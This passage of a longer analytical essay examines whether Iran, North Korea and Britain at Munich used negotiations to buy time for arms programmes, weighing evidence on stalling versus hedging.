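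On 23 March 2005 Iran offered the Europeans a mechanism of this kind. Iran would enrich uranium but limit the programme's expansion, forgo reprocessing and turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel straight away. Inspectors could be present continuously at the main plants. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rouhani had described the Iranian approach in similar terms at a press conference that year, saying that Iran's formula gave real guarantees while allowing it to develop its technology.

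These limits would have made cheating easier to detect and left less enriched uranium available for a bomb. But they would not have removed the danger that worried the Europeans, because Iran would still have gained experience running centrifuges and kept the plant where it could use that experience if it later expelled the inspectors.

The Europeans still wanted Iran to end the programme completely, according to the Arms Control Association. In late April Iran began threatening to restart Isfahan. At a meeting on 25 May it agreed to extend the suspension. PBS's *Iran Agrees to Continue Moratorium on Nuclear Activities* (2005) reported that the extension put off a referral to the Security Council.

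Two months later, Mohammad-Reza Sa'idi of Iran's atomic energy organisation complained on television that the European offer did not adequately deal with Isfahan or Natanz. He also described a letter from Rouhani to the three governments. In MEMRI's translation, the letter "withdrew from" the March offer, which leaves it unclear whether Iran was cancelling that offer or reducing its demands.

In August the Europeans presented a full proposal. According to a summary by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Iran would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess plutonium, and would keep conversion at Isfahan suspended. It could buy reactor fuel and send it elsewhere for disposal after use. Iran rejected the proposal and restarted conversion at Isfahan that month, but did not yet restart the centrifuges at Natanz.

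Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had just succeeded Khatami as president, and Rouhani soon lost his post as negotiator. The change of government made a settlement less likely, but it does not explain the quarrel over enrichment. Sa'idi had made his complaint before Ahmadinejad took office, and Rouhani had said in June 2004 that Iran would not stop building a fuel cycle under any condition.

Even the restart did not bring an immediate referral. RFE/RL reported that in September the Europeans withdrew a draft that would have sent the case to the Security Council and proposed a milder text. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would also end its suspension of enrichment. The Board decided to refer the case, the IAEA conveyed the decision to the United Nations on 4 February (United Nations 2006), and Iran resumed enrichment the same month.

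### What Rouhani admitted

Rouhani's speech is the most often cited evidence that Iran was stalling. He gave it to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, a state body that makes policy on education and research, with Khatami in the audience. The journal *Rahbord*, which Rouhani edited, published it in September 2005.

The United States Institute of Peace's *Rouhani in his own words* quotes him as telling the council that Iran had suspended work only "in those areas where we did not have technical problems". He added that the "calm environment" of the talks had let Iran complete the Isfahan plant.

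In the first remark, he may have been repeating a European accusation, apparently without disputing it, rather than giving his own view. RFE/RL's *Iran*, which summarises the original in *Rahbord*, describes him as reporting what the Europeans had come to believe about the suspension. The admission about Isfahan is his own in both versions.

The remark is wrong as a description of the whole programme. Iran still had technical work to do at Natanz when it stopped. According to the IAEA's November 2004 report, Iran had fed uranium into no more than 19 centrifuges in its earlier tests at a Tehran workshop. It had first put gas into a centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant in June 2003 and was still finishing the installation of the cascade in October.

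A better argument that Iran was stalling is that it gave up little at first by suspending enrichment. The large plant at Natanz would need far more gas than Iran had, and Isfahan could not yet supply it. Iran could therefore stop the centrifuges and finish the earlier stage of the process at Isfahan, losing less than it would have once both plants were ready.

The date of the speech also limits what it can prove. The United States Institute of Peace places it in mid-2005, but Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, infers from dates in the text that Rouhani spoke during Ramadan in October or November 2004. A copy catalogued under Rowhani (2004) is dated 1 November. Rouhani closed by telling his listeners to pray and break their fast, which supports the earlier date. He therefore probably spoke two weeks before the Paris Agreement took effect. His remarks about working on Isfahan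 during the talks would then describe the first two suspensions, which did not cover conversion, rather than the third, which did.

Kane nevertheless thinks the speech confirms what Western cynics had suspected, that Iran used the calm of the negotiations to hide deliberate progress on its nuclear programme. In Kane's reading, Rouhani saw little to gain from the Europeans except time. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, also argues that Iran improved its facilities during the talks, and finds the same theme in a book Rouhani published in 2011.

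But Kane also points out that Rouhani was speaking to Iranian policymakers to defend the decision to negotiate, so he had reason to assure them that the talks were not slowing the programme. He did not tell them, as he often told Western journalists, that the programme was solely peaceful and the suspension temporary. The speech appeared in print after Ahmadinejad won the presidency, when Rouhani's faction was defending its record against the new government. Both when he gave the speech and when it was published, he would have wanted to appear to have conceded nothing.

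Peter Jenkins, Britain's envoy to the IAEA at the time, denies that Iran duped the Europeans. The inspection record supports him on Isfahan. Iran had given the IAEA preliminary design information for the plant there in July 2000, and inspectors had been checking it ever since. An IAEA report from February 2004 describes the plant as under construction. When Iran began running uranium through it in March, the Europeans were in a position to know about the work. They had accepted a suspension that left the plant out, and in November they insisted on including it.

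Iran did mislead the inspectors about other things. In October 2003 it gave the IAEA what it called a full picture of its nuclear activities, but did not mention that it had acquired designs for the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge. Libya then exposed the supplier who had sold Iran the designs. Rouhani claimed that Iran had intended to disclose the purchase later, and admitted that the discovery had seriously damaged the talks. The omission is better evidence of bad faith than the work at Isfahan, because Iran had promised full disclosure but had not yet clearly promised to stop conversion.

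### Whether Iran would have accepted a deal

Rouhani said in one passage that even fruitless talks would put off the Security Council, perhaps by a year, and that Iran could use the time to work on its technology. He also hoped to present the world with a finished fuel cycle that it would have to accept, as it had accepted Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment. He denied that Iran had ever wanted a bomb.

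Iran also tried to use the time to prepare its economy for sanctions. According to Kane, officials held meetings on this in 2003 and 2004, but Rouhani admitted that the government had struggled to carry out its plans. He told the council that nobody could change a whole economy in six months.

In the same speech he called a political agreement that allowed Iran to operate its fuel cycle "very desirable" and possibly achievable. He ended by suggesting that both sides might settle for less than they wanted. He also claimed that Iran could have reached an accord with France and Germany if Britain and the United States had not interfered. A negotiator defending himself at home could have blamed foreigners for the failure in any case, but he had less reason to tell hardliners that he might compromise.

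These passages fit hedging better than stalling. Iran appears to have wanted a settlement that included enrichment, and to have valued the delay whether or not it got one. The March 2005 offer also suggests hedging, because Iran proposed specific restrictions and not just more talks. But the offer is not conclusive, since Iran may have expected the Europeans to refuse it.

It is harder to tell whether Iran would have accepted any deal that the Europeans could have accepted at the time. Iran insisted on keeping some enrichment, which the Europeans refused to allow. If neither side would ever have moved, no agreement was possible, and both were negotiating for the side effects of the talks. Accusing only Iran of stalling would then be unfair, since the Europeans also knew what the other side had ruled out. If the Europeans might have accepted a small, closely inspected enrichment programme,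 as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal, then Iran was making a serious opening offer. The 2015 deal shows that such a compromise was possible in principle, but by then Iran had a much larger programme and the United States had joined the talks.

It is also uncertain whether Iran would have respected permanent limits. It kept to the Paris suspension for nine months, from November 2004 until it restarted work at Isfahan the following August, but it had promised to suspend only during talks.

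### What the programme gained and lost

Isfahan moved from construction to small-scale production during the first year of talks. Iran began testing the plant in March 2004 and had made 40 to 45 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas by June. The plant was designed to produce gas containing 200 tonnes of uranium a year. In August Iran began a larger test with 37 tonnes of yellowcake. By mid-October it had fed in 22.5 tonnes and made no gas, only about 2 tonnes of uranium tetrafluoride, the compound made just before the gas, and 17.5 tonnes of uranium in intermediate products and waste. When Rouhani claimed a few weeks later that the plant was complete, it could make the gas but had yet to show that it could do so in quantity.

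The number of centrifuges also grew, by Rouhani's account, from about 150 when the talks began to about 500 when he spoke. The first figure is close to the 164 machines in the cascade that inspectors saw in October 2003. Iran could add machines because the Tehran suspension did not stop assembly at once and Iran resumed assembly after June 2004. Rouhani called the machines "ready and operational", but Iran was not using them to enrich uranium.

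Iran's losses came mainly at Natanz, where no centrifuge enriched uranium for about 27 months, from November 2003 to February 2006. Iran could have continued its tests then without waiting for Isfahan, because it had already fed gas into centrifuges at the pilot plant before Isfahan produced any gas.

Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5 per cent, a level used in reactor fuel, about two months after it resumed enrichment. Rouhani had predicted in his speech that reaching that level would take a few months. If Iran could have done the same at the end of 2003, the suspension delayed it by roughly two years. The delay may have been shorter, since Iran had fewer centrifuges in 2003 and still had to get its first full cascade working.

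Commercial-scale enrichment also fell behind schedule. Iran had planned to start moving centrifuges into the large plant in early 2005, but only after tests at the pilot plant had confirmed the design, and the suspension ruled out those tests. By April 2007, only fourteen months after enrichment resumed, Iran had assembled roughly 1,300 centrifuges in eight cascades at the large plant, according to RFE/RL. The 2003 cascade had contained about an eighth as many.

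Isfahan also produced far more after the suspension than during the talks. Kane, citing the IAEA, puts its output between September 2005 and April 2006 at 110 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enough for about ten weapons if Iran had enriched it to 90 per cent. Iran could produce at this rate partly because it had finished the plant while negotiating. The Paris Agreement may have prevented Iran from making a similar amount between November 2004 and August 2005, though the plant might have worked less well at first.

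### What would have happened without the talks

If Rouhani was right that the Board would otherwise have referred Iran to the Security Council in November 2003, the talks delayed the referral by 27 months, more than twice the year he had hoped to gain. But a referral does not by itself stop a state from building a conversion plant, and after the Board referred Iran in February 2006, the Security Council took until December to impose sanctions.

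If the Council had moved at the same speed after a referral in November 2003, it would have imposed sanctions around September 2004. Isfahan had already made its first gas by then. Iran had also been building the plant on its own since a foreign contract fell through in 1997, so a ban on imports might not have stopped it. On this estimate, the talks did rather little for Isfahan, although Rouhani praised the calm they created. But the Council might have acted faster in 2003, when American influence was greater, or Russia and China might have blocked sanctions.

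Rouhani said that after their victory in Iraq the Americans had considered sanctions or even military operations against Iran, but he offered no evidence that they had decided to attack. If the Europeans prevented a bombing campaign in 2003 or 2004, they saved Iran much more time than it lost to the suspension. If Washington was only going to press for sanctions, Iran may have lost time overall, because it left its centrifuges idle to avoid a penalty that would not have stopped them.

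The talks may not have caused even that loss. Rouhani claimed that Iran would have suspended part of its fuel cycle on its own initiative, and Natanz might have been idle for some of those months anyway. It is less likely that Iran would have kept the centrifuges off for more than two years, or closed Isfahan for nine months, without a negotiation to protect. In February 2004 Gary Samore of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, told VOA that Iran had been at least a couple of years from running a production-scale centrifuge plant. Three years later it was still installing the first few per cent of the more than 50,000 centrifuges planned for Natanz.

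## Freezing one route while another stays open: North Korea, 1993 to 2010

In 1994 North Korea froze its whole plutonium programme under an agreement with the United States. It kept to the freeze for eight years, but from about 1997 it was secretly acquiring centrifuges, which could give it enriched uranium for bombs. It is unclear whether North Korea had been playing for time all along, as critics concluded. It had frozen an advanced programme before it started on one that barely existed, and the United States fell years behind on its own commitments.

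### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not accept inspections until 1992, nearly five years late according to Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (2003). The country had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, since 1986. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, which could help show how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

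On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It began talks with the United States in June and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken legal effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022), North Korea argued when it left the treaty in 2003 that it had already given notice in 1993.

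At the June 1993 meeting North Korea proposed to exchange its reactors for Western ones. The two sides then argued for more than a year about the order of the steps and who would supply the new reactors. Meanwhile North Korea kept inspectors out of its reprocessing plant. In 1994 its technicians began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, with no inspectors present.

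The Clinton administration reportedly made detailed plans to bomb the complex. Pollack describes an attack that would have entombed the plutonium in the reactor and destroyed the reprocessing plant. Officials assumed the attack would start a full-scale war in Korea, and opinions differ on whether Clinton was prepared to order it. The administration was also seeking sanctions, but it could not count on China's vote in the Security Council or on Japan's active support.

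In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, offered a freeze in exchange for new talks with Washington. The offer removed the immediate danger of a preventive attack. North Korea had good reason to make it then, whether it only wanted time or wanted the reactor exchange it had proposed a year before. Kim died in July, and North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

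### What North Korea stopped and what it put off

North Korea promised to freeze its 5-megawatt reactor and its reprocessing plant, and to stop building a 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. North Korea stopped all this work on 2 November, almost three weeks before the deadline (Wilborn, 1995, *Strategic Implications of the U.S.-DPRK Framework Agreement*).

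The United States then paid to have about 8,000 spent fuel rods sealed in containers, which took from 1996 to 2000. Robert Alvarez (2020), an American official who went to Yongbyon to arrange this, recalled that the leader of the North Korean experts clearly understood that the visit would halt his life's work. But the rods stayed in North Korea.

In return, the United States promised to lead an international consortium that would build two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. The consortium was called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also promised to move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations.

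Light-water reactors, a common type in power stations, also make plutonium. In 2000 Republican critics in Congress claimed that the two promised to North Korea could supply 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins (2000) rejected this as a fallacy in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*. Extracting the plutonium is harder and more costly than with North Korea's own reactor design. The operator also has to shut the reactor down to unload it, and satellites can detect the shutdown. North Korea would also have needed enriched fuel from abroad.

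The agreement and the later reactor contract tied each side's steps to the other's.

| What KEDO would do | What North Korea would do in step with it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the reactor contract | Admit routine inspections at declared sites outside the freeze | Contract signed in December 1995 |
| Build a "significant portion" of the first reactor | Satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium work | Not reached; KEDO poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002 |
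| Deliver the key nuclear components | Send the spent fuel abroad | Not reached |
| Finish the first reactor | Begin dismantling its old reactors and reprocessing plant | Not reached |
| Finish the second reactor | Complete the dismantling | Not reached |

This schedule postponed for years the inspections that North Korea had refused in 1993. Christopher Lawrence explains how in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020). North Korea's negotiators wanted to keep the leverage they had from unanswered questions about its past until the new reactors were well advanced. American law prohibited delivering nuclear components to a country not in good standing with the IAEA. The Americans therefore asked experts how much of a reactor KEDO could build without those components, and set the inspections for that point. Diplomats came to call this the "percent solution".

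Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, argued that the delay did little harm because the waste sites would still be there in five years and KEDO could withhold the components until the inspectors had finished. Senator John McCain objected that North Korea would receive benefits without first accounting for the plutonium it might have diverted. The IAEA needed three or four years to complete its inspections, and a late start would hold up the reactors further, so the United States pressed North Korea to begin cooperating early. But every delay in construction put off the date by which North Korea had to disclose its past work.

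### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Siegfried Hecker's *Technical summary of DPRK nuclear program* (2005) estimates that the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor would have made 56 kilograms a year and the unfinished 200-megawatt reactor 220. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States, had visited Yongbyon in 2004. A CIA estimate of November 2002, available from the Federation of American Scientists, gives about 275 kilograms a year for the two together, but says North Korea would have needed several years to complete them. *North Korea's Choice*, by Hecker, Lee and Braun, puts the combined figure at roughly 300.

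The number of bombs depends on how much plutonium each contains. Pollack equates 275 kilograms with more than forty bombs a year, while Lawrence writes of around thirty. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which would make the same output enough for 55.

The total North Korea gave up depends even more on when it would have finished the large reactors. The rough calculation below uses Hecker's 2005 rates, 6 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, and a freeze from November 1994 to January 2003.

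| What North Korea would have run without the freeze | Plutonium forgone | Bombs |
|---|---|---|
| The small reactor only | about 50 kg | about 8 |
| The small reactor, and the 50-megawatt one for two years | about 160 kg | about 27 |
| The small reactor, and both large ones for two years | about 600 kg | about 100 |

Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. To reach that number at these rates, North Korea would have had to finish both large reactors by about the beginning of 2001. That is doubtful, because the country had lost its Soviet subsidies, and Pollack estimates that a famine in the mid-1990s killed as many as 2.5 million people. The most cautious estimate of the loss is therefore the eight bombs' worth from the small reactor.

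Lawrence's claim that North Korea gave up more than 98 per cent of its "emerging" plutonium complex also counts the unfinished reactors. But those reactors remained lost after the agreement ended. After eight years without work they were in ruins, and a North Korean official told Hecker in 2010 that they had become scrap metal. A freeze is supposed to leave equipment in place, but this one lasted so long that it had much the same effect on the unfinished reactors as dismantling them.

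The freeze did not reduce the plutonium North Korea already had. The CIA thought the country had made enough for one or two bombs before 1992. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* estimates six to eight, assuming the reactor operated normally for four years and ran about 80 per cent of the time. That is probably too high, because American satellites had seen the reactor running only intermittently. The sealed fuel rods held another 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which thought North Korea could extract it within weeks of reopening the reprocessing plant.

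### The uranium route

One specialist whom Pollack cites dates North Korea's interest in centrifuges to the late 1980s. Lawrence writes that the country abandoned this work after modest studies, and that the available intelligence suggests the programme was dormant until 1997. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* repeats the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of a CIA report from June 2002. According to that report, Pakistan supplied centrifuges and weapon design data in 1997 in exchange for missile technology.

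Outsiders learned of this slowly. According to an American energy department document from 1999, North Korea was in the early stages of acquiring an enrichment capability, and a South Korean defence official later said that his country had given Washington similar intelligence that year. The Clinton administration received other scattered reports in 1999 and 2000, but none was conclusive. In 2001 senior officials of the new Bush administration still acknowledged that North Korea was meeting its obligations under the Agreed Framework.

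The CIA later reported that North Korea began seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. By the summer of 2002 American analysts had concluded that it had a covert enrichment programme. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

These were predictions about a plant not yet working. Pollack reports that Richard Garwin, a physicist and weapons expert, estimated that 1,300 high-performance centrifuges would need about three years to make enough uranium for one bomb of the simplest design. One report suggested that North Korea's machines might have only a third of that capacity, in which case the same number would need about nine years.

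Whether the programme broke the agreement is also disputed. The freeze applied to named plutonium facilities. But North Korea had promised to "consistently take steps" to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment plants, and buying centrifuges in secret is hard to reconcile with that promise. Pollack thinks North Korean officials may have believed they had some leeway. They had no working plant to declare, they did not have to open undeclared sites until the first reactor was well advanced, and the new reactors would need enriched fuel.

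### The end of the freeze

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and demanded that North Korea dismantle the programme before any further talks. By his own account, he presented no specific evidence. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan denied the charge. North Korean officials then conferred through the night, and the next day Kim's superior, Kang Sok Ju, gave an answer that Kelly took as admitting the programme and declaring the Agreed Framework "nullified". North Korean officials said afterwards that Kang had claimed only a right to nuclear weapons. Kang told an American journalist that the agreement was hanging by a thread.

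On 25 October North Korea's foreign ministry offered to address American concerns in exchange for a non-aggression treaty. The Bush administration refused to negotiate, saying this would reward a violation. John Bolton, then under-secretary for arms control, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

KEDO suspended the fuel oil deliveries in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants, disabled the IAEA's monitoring equipment and expelled the inspectors. It withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor the same month (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*, 2016).

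The United States had abandoned a freeze that inspectors could check because of an enrichment plant that the CIA thought was at least three years from operating. Ignoring the centrifuges could have let North Korea finish the plant while still receiving fuel oil, but Washington could have pressed for an end to enrichment without stopping the oil. The plutonium was also a much more urgent danger. North Korea used plutonium in its first nuclear test, in 2006. Hecker estimated in the Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* that the country had separated 40 to 50 kilograms before the test, enough for six to eight bombs. Half or more of that could have come from the rods sealed during the freeze.

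On 12 November 2010, North Korea invited Hecker and two colleagues to Yongbyon and showed them an enrichment hall. The visit confirmed that North Korea had a substantial uranium programme, but it could not show how far that programme had advanced by 2002.

### The Six-Party Talks

The two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began talks in Beijing in August 2003. This time there was no freeze, and the restarted Yongbyon reactor produced roughly one more bomb's worth of plutonium for each year of talks.

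The parties disagreed first about preconditions. The Bush administration had said it would "talk" but not "negotiate", and wanted North Korea to dismantle its programme before receiving anything. North Korea wanted the two sides to take steps in turn. In 2005 its negotiator Kim Gye Gwan told unofficial American visitors that there would be no deal without a light-water reactor. In a joint statement that September, the parties agreed on the aim of a Korea without nuclear weapons but left much of the sequence of steps for later.

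Two months later, North Korea accused the United States of violating the spirit of this statement. Washington had imposed financial sanctions on Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank it accused of laundering North Korean money, and North Korean funds there were frozen. North Korea suspended the talks in response to the sanctions. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear device with a yield of about one kiloton. Chinese specialists thought it had aimed for four kilotons, and called the test "successful, but not perfect".

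The Bush administration then softened its position. But when a new round of talks opened in March 2007, North Korea's delegates walked out because the money had not arrived. Technical problems had delayed the transfer, and the six delegations barely negotiated while they waited. The money reached North Korea in June. The dispute had stopped or disrupted the talks for about nineteen months, long enough for the reactor to make plutonium for one or two more bombs.

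In July 2007 North Korea shut down the reactor at Yongbyon. It then began to disable the plants there, removing or damaging equipment so that a restart would take months, and in June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. But it never finished disabling the plants, because the parties disagreed about verification. The United States wanted written rules for checking North Korea's declaration of its nuclear work, including the right to take samples, and North Korea would not accept them. The last session of the talks ended without agreement in December 2008, and in 2009 North Korea left the talks and tested a second device.

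This history shows how disputes over procedure can take up years of a negotiation. A party can contest whether talks should start, who should move first, whether money has arrived and how to verify the result, without rejecting the final aim. These disputes can also be genuine, since North Korea had reason to want its money and the United States had reason to want samples from a country that had hidden its centrifuges.

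Zhou and van Wyk (2021), in *North Korea's Entrapment and Time Delay Tactics during Nuclear Negotiations*, argue that the delay was deliberate. They apply a model by Amira Galin in which a negotiator passes through five stages:

1. slowing the talks down;
2. avoiding a final agreement;
3. prolonging the talks by diversion;
4. dragging them out until circumstances change;
5. exhausting the opponents until they concede.

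They treat the quarrel over the bank as both slowing and diversion. For the fourth stage, they cite South Korean tourism and an industrial park in the North, which brought in money while Washington was trying to apply pressure. They also cite 2008 reports of a nearly finished missile test site. For the fifth, they point to the nuclear tests and the introduction of unrelated issues. In their view, the United States and South Korea became trapped because each decision to keep talking left them with fewer options.

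Zhou and van Wyk make a good case that North Korea lost less by delaying because the allies disagreed. Their evidence of its intentions is much weaker. They do not separately analyse the stage of avoiding a final agreement, which would best distinguish stalling from hard bargaining. They cite no North Korean documents, and largely infer the purpose of the delays from North Korea having kept its programme. They also leave out the first four rounds because these lacked the delay and entrapment they wanted to study, so they chose their cases partly by the result.

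The bank dispute fits their argument poorly. They call it an excuse, but they also write that the sanctions had strangled North Korea's economy, which would make the complaint serious. North Korea also shut down its reactor within weeks of receiving the money. If the dispute had been only a pretext, it would more likely have found another one.

The 2006 test was also an odd move for a state that wanted talks as protection, since the test might have ended them. Zhou and van Wyk reply that North Korea was raising the stakes to force a concession. That is plausible, and Washington did give way over the bank, but a state that takes such risks for a concession may be bargaining as well as buying time. The missile site shows that military work continued during the talks, but it would also have continued if North Korea had been hedging.

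### Stalling, hedging or waiting for a collapse

The argument that North Korea was stalling from the start rests on the fact that it kept the spent fuel, delayed the inspections and secretly bought centrifuges. It also blocked American proposals to open liaison offices in the two capitals, although it said it wanted normal relations. Pollack suggests that it may have hoped this would hurry the Americans into carrying out the rest of the agreement.

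Lawrence thinks this theory makes little sense. North Korea would have had to sacrifice a well-developed plutonium programme to buy time for a uranium programme that did not exist, and to demand reactors it could not run without foreign help. This objection is strong but not decisive, because North Korea faced a possible attack and a failing economy in 1994, and a government in that position might give up a great deal for a few years of safety. The date of the centrifuge purchases is better evidence against the theory. A government that had planned from the beginning to switch to uranium would probably not have waited until 1997 to buy centrifuges, although North Korea may only have found a willing supplier then.

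In Lawrence's own account, North Korea wanted the reactors because they would have tied the United States to it. Coal or oil power stations would have been quicker and cheaper to build. But most of the cost of nuclear power is upfront, and the reactors would have needed foreign fuel and expertise for decades, so a country that paid for them would have had a reason to stay involved. This was meant to solve a commitment problem on the leading state's side, because North Korea feared that the Americans would lose interest once it had disarmed. North Korea resisted South Korean reactors and fought for a visible American role.

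Congress prevented most of this. Many members saw the reactors as a bribe, so they allowed no American money for them, and American funding for KEDO as a whole was in effect limited to $30 million a year. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the construction. By 2002 the first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to operate before 2008. The American failure slowed the work, as did North Korea's 1998 missile test and its quarrel with South Korea. Lawrence interprets the centrifuges as a hedge against American default, acquired when North Korea was losing confidence in the agreement.

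Hedging explains the sequence of events better than stalling does, but Lawrence cannot prove it. He had no access to North Korean officials or internal documents, and relied on public statements and the recollections of Americans. Two of the American officials he interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, blamed the agreement's collapse solely on North Korean cheating. If North Korea was hedging, we would expect it to give up the centrifuges once the reactors and diplomatic relations were secure, but the agreement never reached that point.

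Hecker also describes a two-track policy in which North Korea pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time. In a slide presentation, Hecker (2022) lists "diplomacy used to buy time" among common views of North Korea, and calls the charge that it cheated on every agreement "neither true nor helpful". Responsible Statecraft (2023), reviewing his book *Hinge Points*, reports his criticism that American governments repeatedly walked away from agreements without properly assessing the technical risks. In the book, Hecker (2023) traces the consequences as North Korea went from no nuclear weapons in 2001 to perhaps 50 in 2021. But both a stalling state and a hedging state could follow a two-track policy, so the description alone does not show that North Korea would have accepted a final deal.

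North Korea in turn accused the United States of stalling. In October 2002 its foreign ministry said that the United States had failed to carry out its obligations because it was "calculating that the DPRK would collapse sooner or later". Wilborn reports that the harshest American critics of the 1994 agreement did think the regime was bound to fall if nobody helped it. But he does not attribute this view to the Clinton administration, which believed that offering North Korea a way out of its difficulties could make a compromise possible. The shortage of money for KEDO is enough to explain most of the American delay before 2001.

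The charge fits the Bush administration better. Pollack describes its policy from 2001 as a "waiting game", and suggests that some officials thought time was against North Korea and that isolation might eventually bring down its government. Officials who believed this had little reason to make concessions for an agreement, and while they waited North Korea went on making plutonium. Hecker and Carlin (2011) observed in *North Korea in 2011* that by that year North Korea was ready to resume diplomacy and had strengthened its position by advancing its programme in the meantime. Washington and Seoul were reluctant to return, partly because of the centrifuges North Korea had revealed in November 2010.

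## What trailing great powers did: Britain in 1938 and the Soviet Union, 1946 to 1969

Iran and North Korea negotiated with a country that could bomb them or damage their trade at little risk to its own survival. A great power is harder to coerce because it can retaliate and makes most of what its programme needs. It can more easily refuse to negotiate, though it may also stall or settle. Britain settled with Germany in 1938, when it trailed in air power and feared German bombers. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons from 1945. It refused some American proposals, negotiated for years over others, and opened talks on missile limits once it had nearly caught up.

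### Munich and the Royal Air Force

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Ripsman and Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and made concessions mainly to gain time to rearm. In their account, the British believed that the balance of power had shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Their argument challenges the long-standing criticism that the agreement was a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler.

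Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, said much the same in private. About a year before Munich, he told his adviser Lord Weir that the air force must build itself up as fast as possible. He hoped his efforts with Germany and Italy would "give us the necessary time". Alistair Lexden, who defends Chamberlain, quotes these words in a letter to the New Statesman (2022).

Britain's air defences were weak. *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of the British official history, records that 29 fighter squadrons could mobilise in September 1938, but only five had modern aircraft, Hurricanes whose guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Squadrons normally went into action with no more than twelve aircraft, so Britain could have sent up about sixty modern fighters. Radar gave partial cover between the Wash and Dungeness, on either side of the Thames estuary, and London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage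 balloons.

A year later, 26 of 39 squadrons flew Hurricanes or Spitfires, and twenty radar stations were working. On 1 July 1940, shortly before the Battle of Britain, the RAF had 546 Hurricanes and Spitfires ready for combat. According to the Canadian government's official history of its air force, Britain completed thirty more radar stations, which could detect low-flying aircraft, just before the main German attacks in August. *Britain's 1939 Defences*, in Papers Past, reports that Air Marshal Robert Saundby defended Munich on these grounds in 1953.

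### What Germany gained in the same year

Germany was rearming too, and the Munich agreement helped it. France lost Czechoslovakia, an ally with some thirty divisions. In March 1939 Germany occupied the Czech lands that Munich had left independent and took their arms factories. It also took gold worth $28.3 million, according to HistoryNet, and 469 armoured vehicles, according to Blumberg. Three of the ten German armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 used Czech tanks.

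Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, accepts that Britain was trying to buy time but argues that its position worsened. Germany had three armoured divisions in 1938 and six a year later. On Germany's western border, France's advantage in divisions fell from 5:1 to 2.5:1. The historian Williamson Murray, on whose work Pischedda relies, concludes that Britain and France would have won a war in 1938 with considerably smaller losses than in the war that began in 1939.

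The figures for air forces are less convincing. Pischedda calculates that the German air force grew by 179 per cent between October 1938 and September 1939, and the British by 91 per cent. But the official history counts 2,999 German combat aircraft in late September 1938. Growth of 179 per cent would have given Germany more than 8,000 a year later, about twice the usual estimate. Pischedda may have counted differently. Germany still had the larger air force in 1939, but the evidence that its lead was growing is stronger for land forces.

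British ministers particularly feared a "knock-out blow", a bombing campaign that would force Britain out of the war. In September 1938 Germany had 1,040 serviceable bombers but only 744 fully trained bomber crews, and its fighters could not have escorted the bombers to Britain from German airfields. Pischedda therefore thinks Germany would have had to conquer France or Belgium first, which would have been much harder in 1938 than it was later. Britain used the year after Munich to strengthen its defences against bombers, while Germany built up the army that would capture airfields within fighter range of Britain.

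A trailing state's position improves with time only if the state grows faster than its rival. Pischedda cites an index that combines military, industrial and population strength. Britain's share of the great powers' total rose from 9.5 per cent in 1934 to 13 per cent in 1939, but Germany's rose from 14 to 24 per cent. Britain therefore fell from about 68 per cent of Germany's strength to 54 per cent.

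The exception is a laggard that needs only a fixed amount of strength. A small nuclear arsenal may deter an attack however many more bombs the leader builds. Air defence is partly like this, since Britain needed to inflict enough losses to make Germany give up daylight bombing, which did not require matching the German air force. The year may therefore have helped Britain survive in 1940, even if it reduced the chance of defeating Germany sooner.

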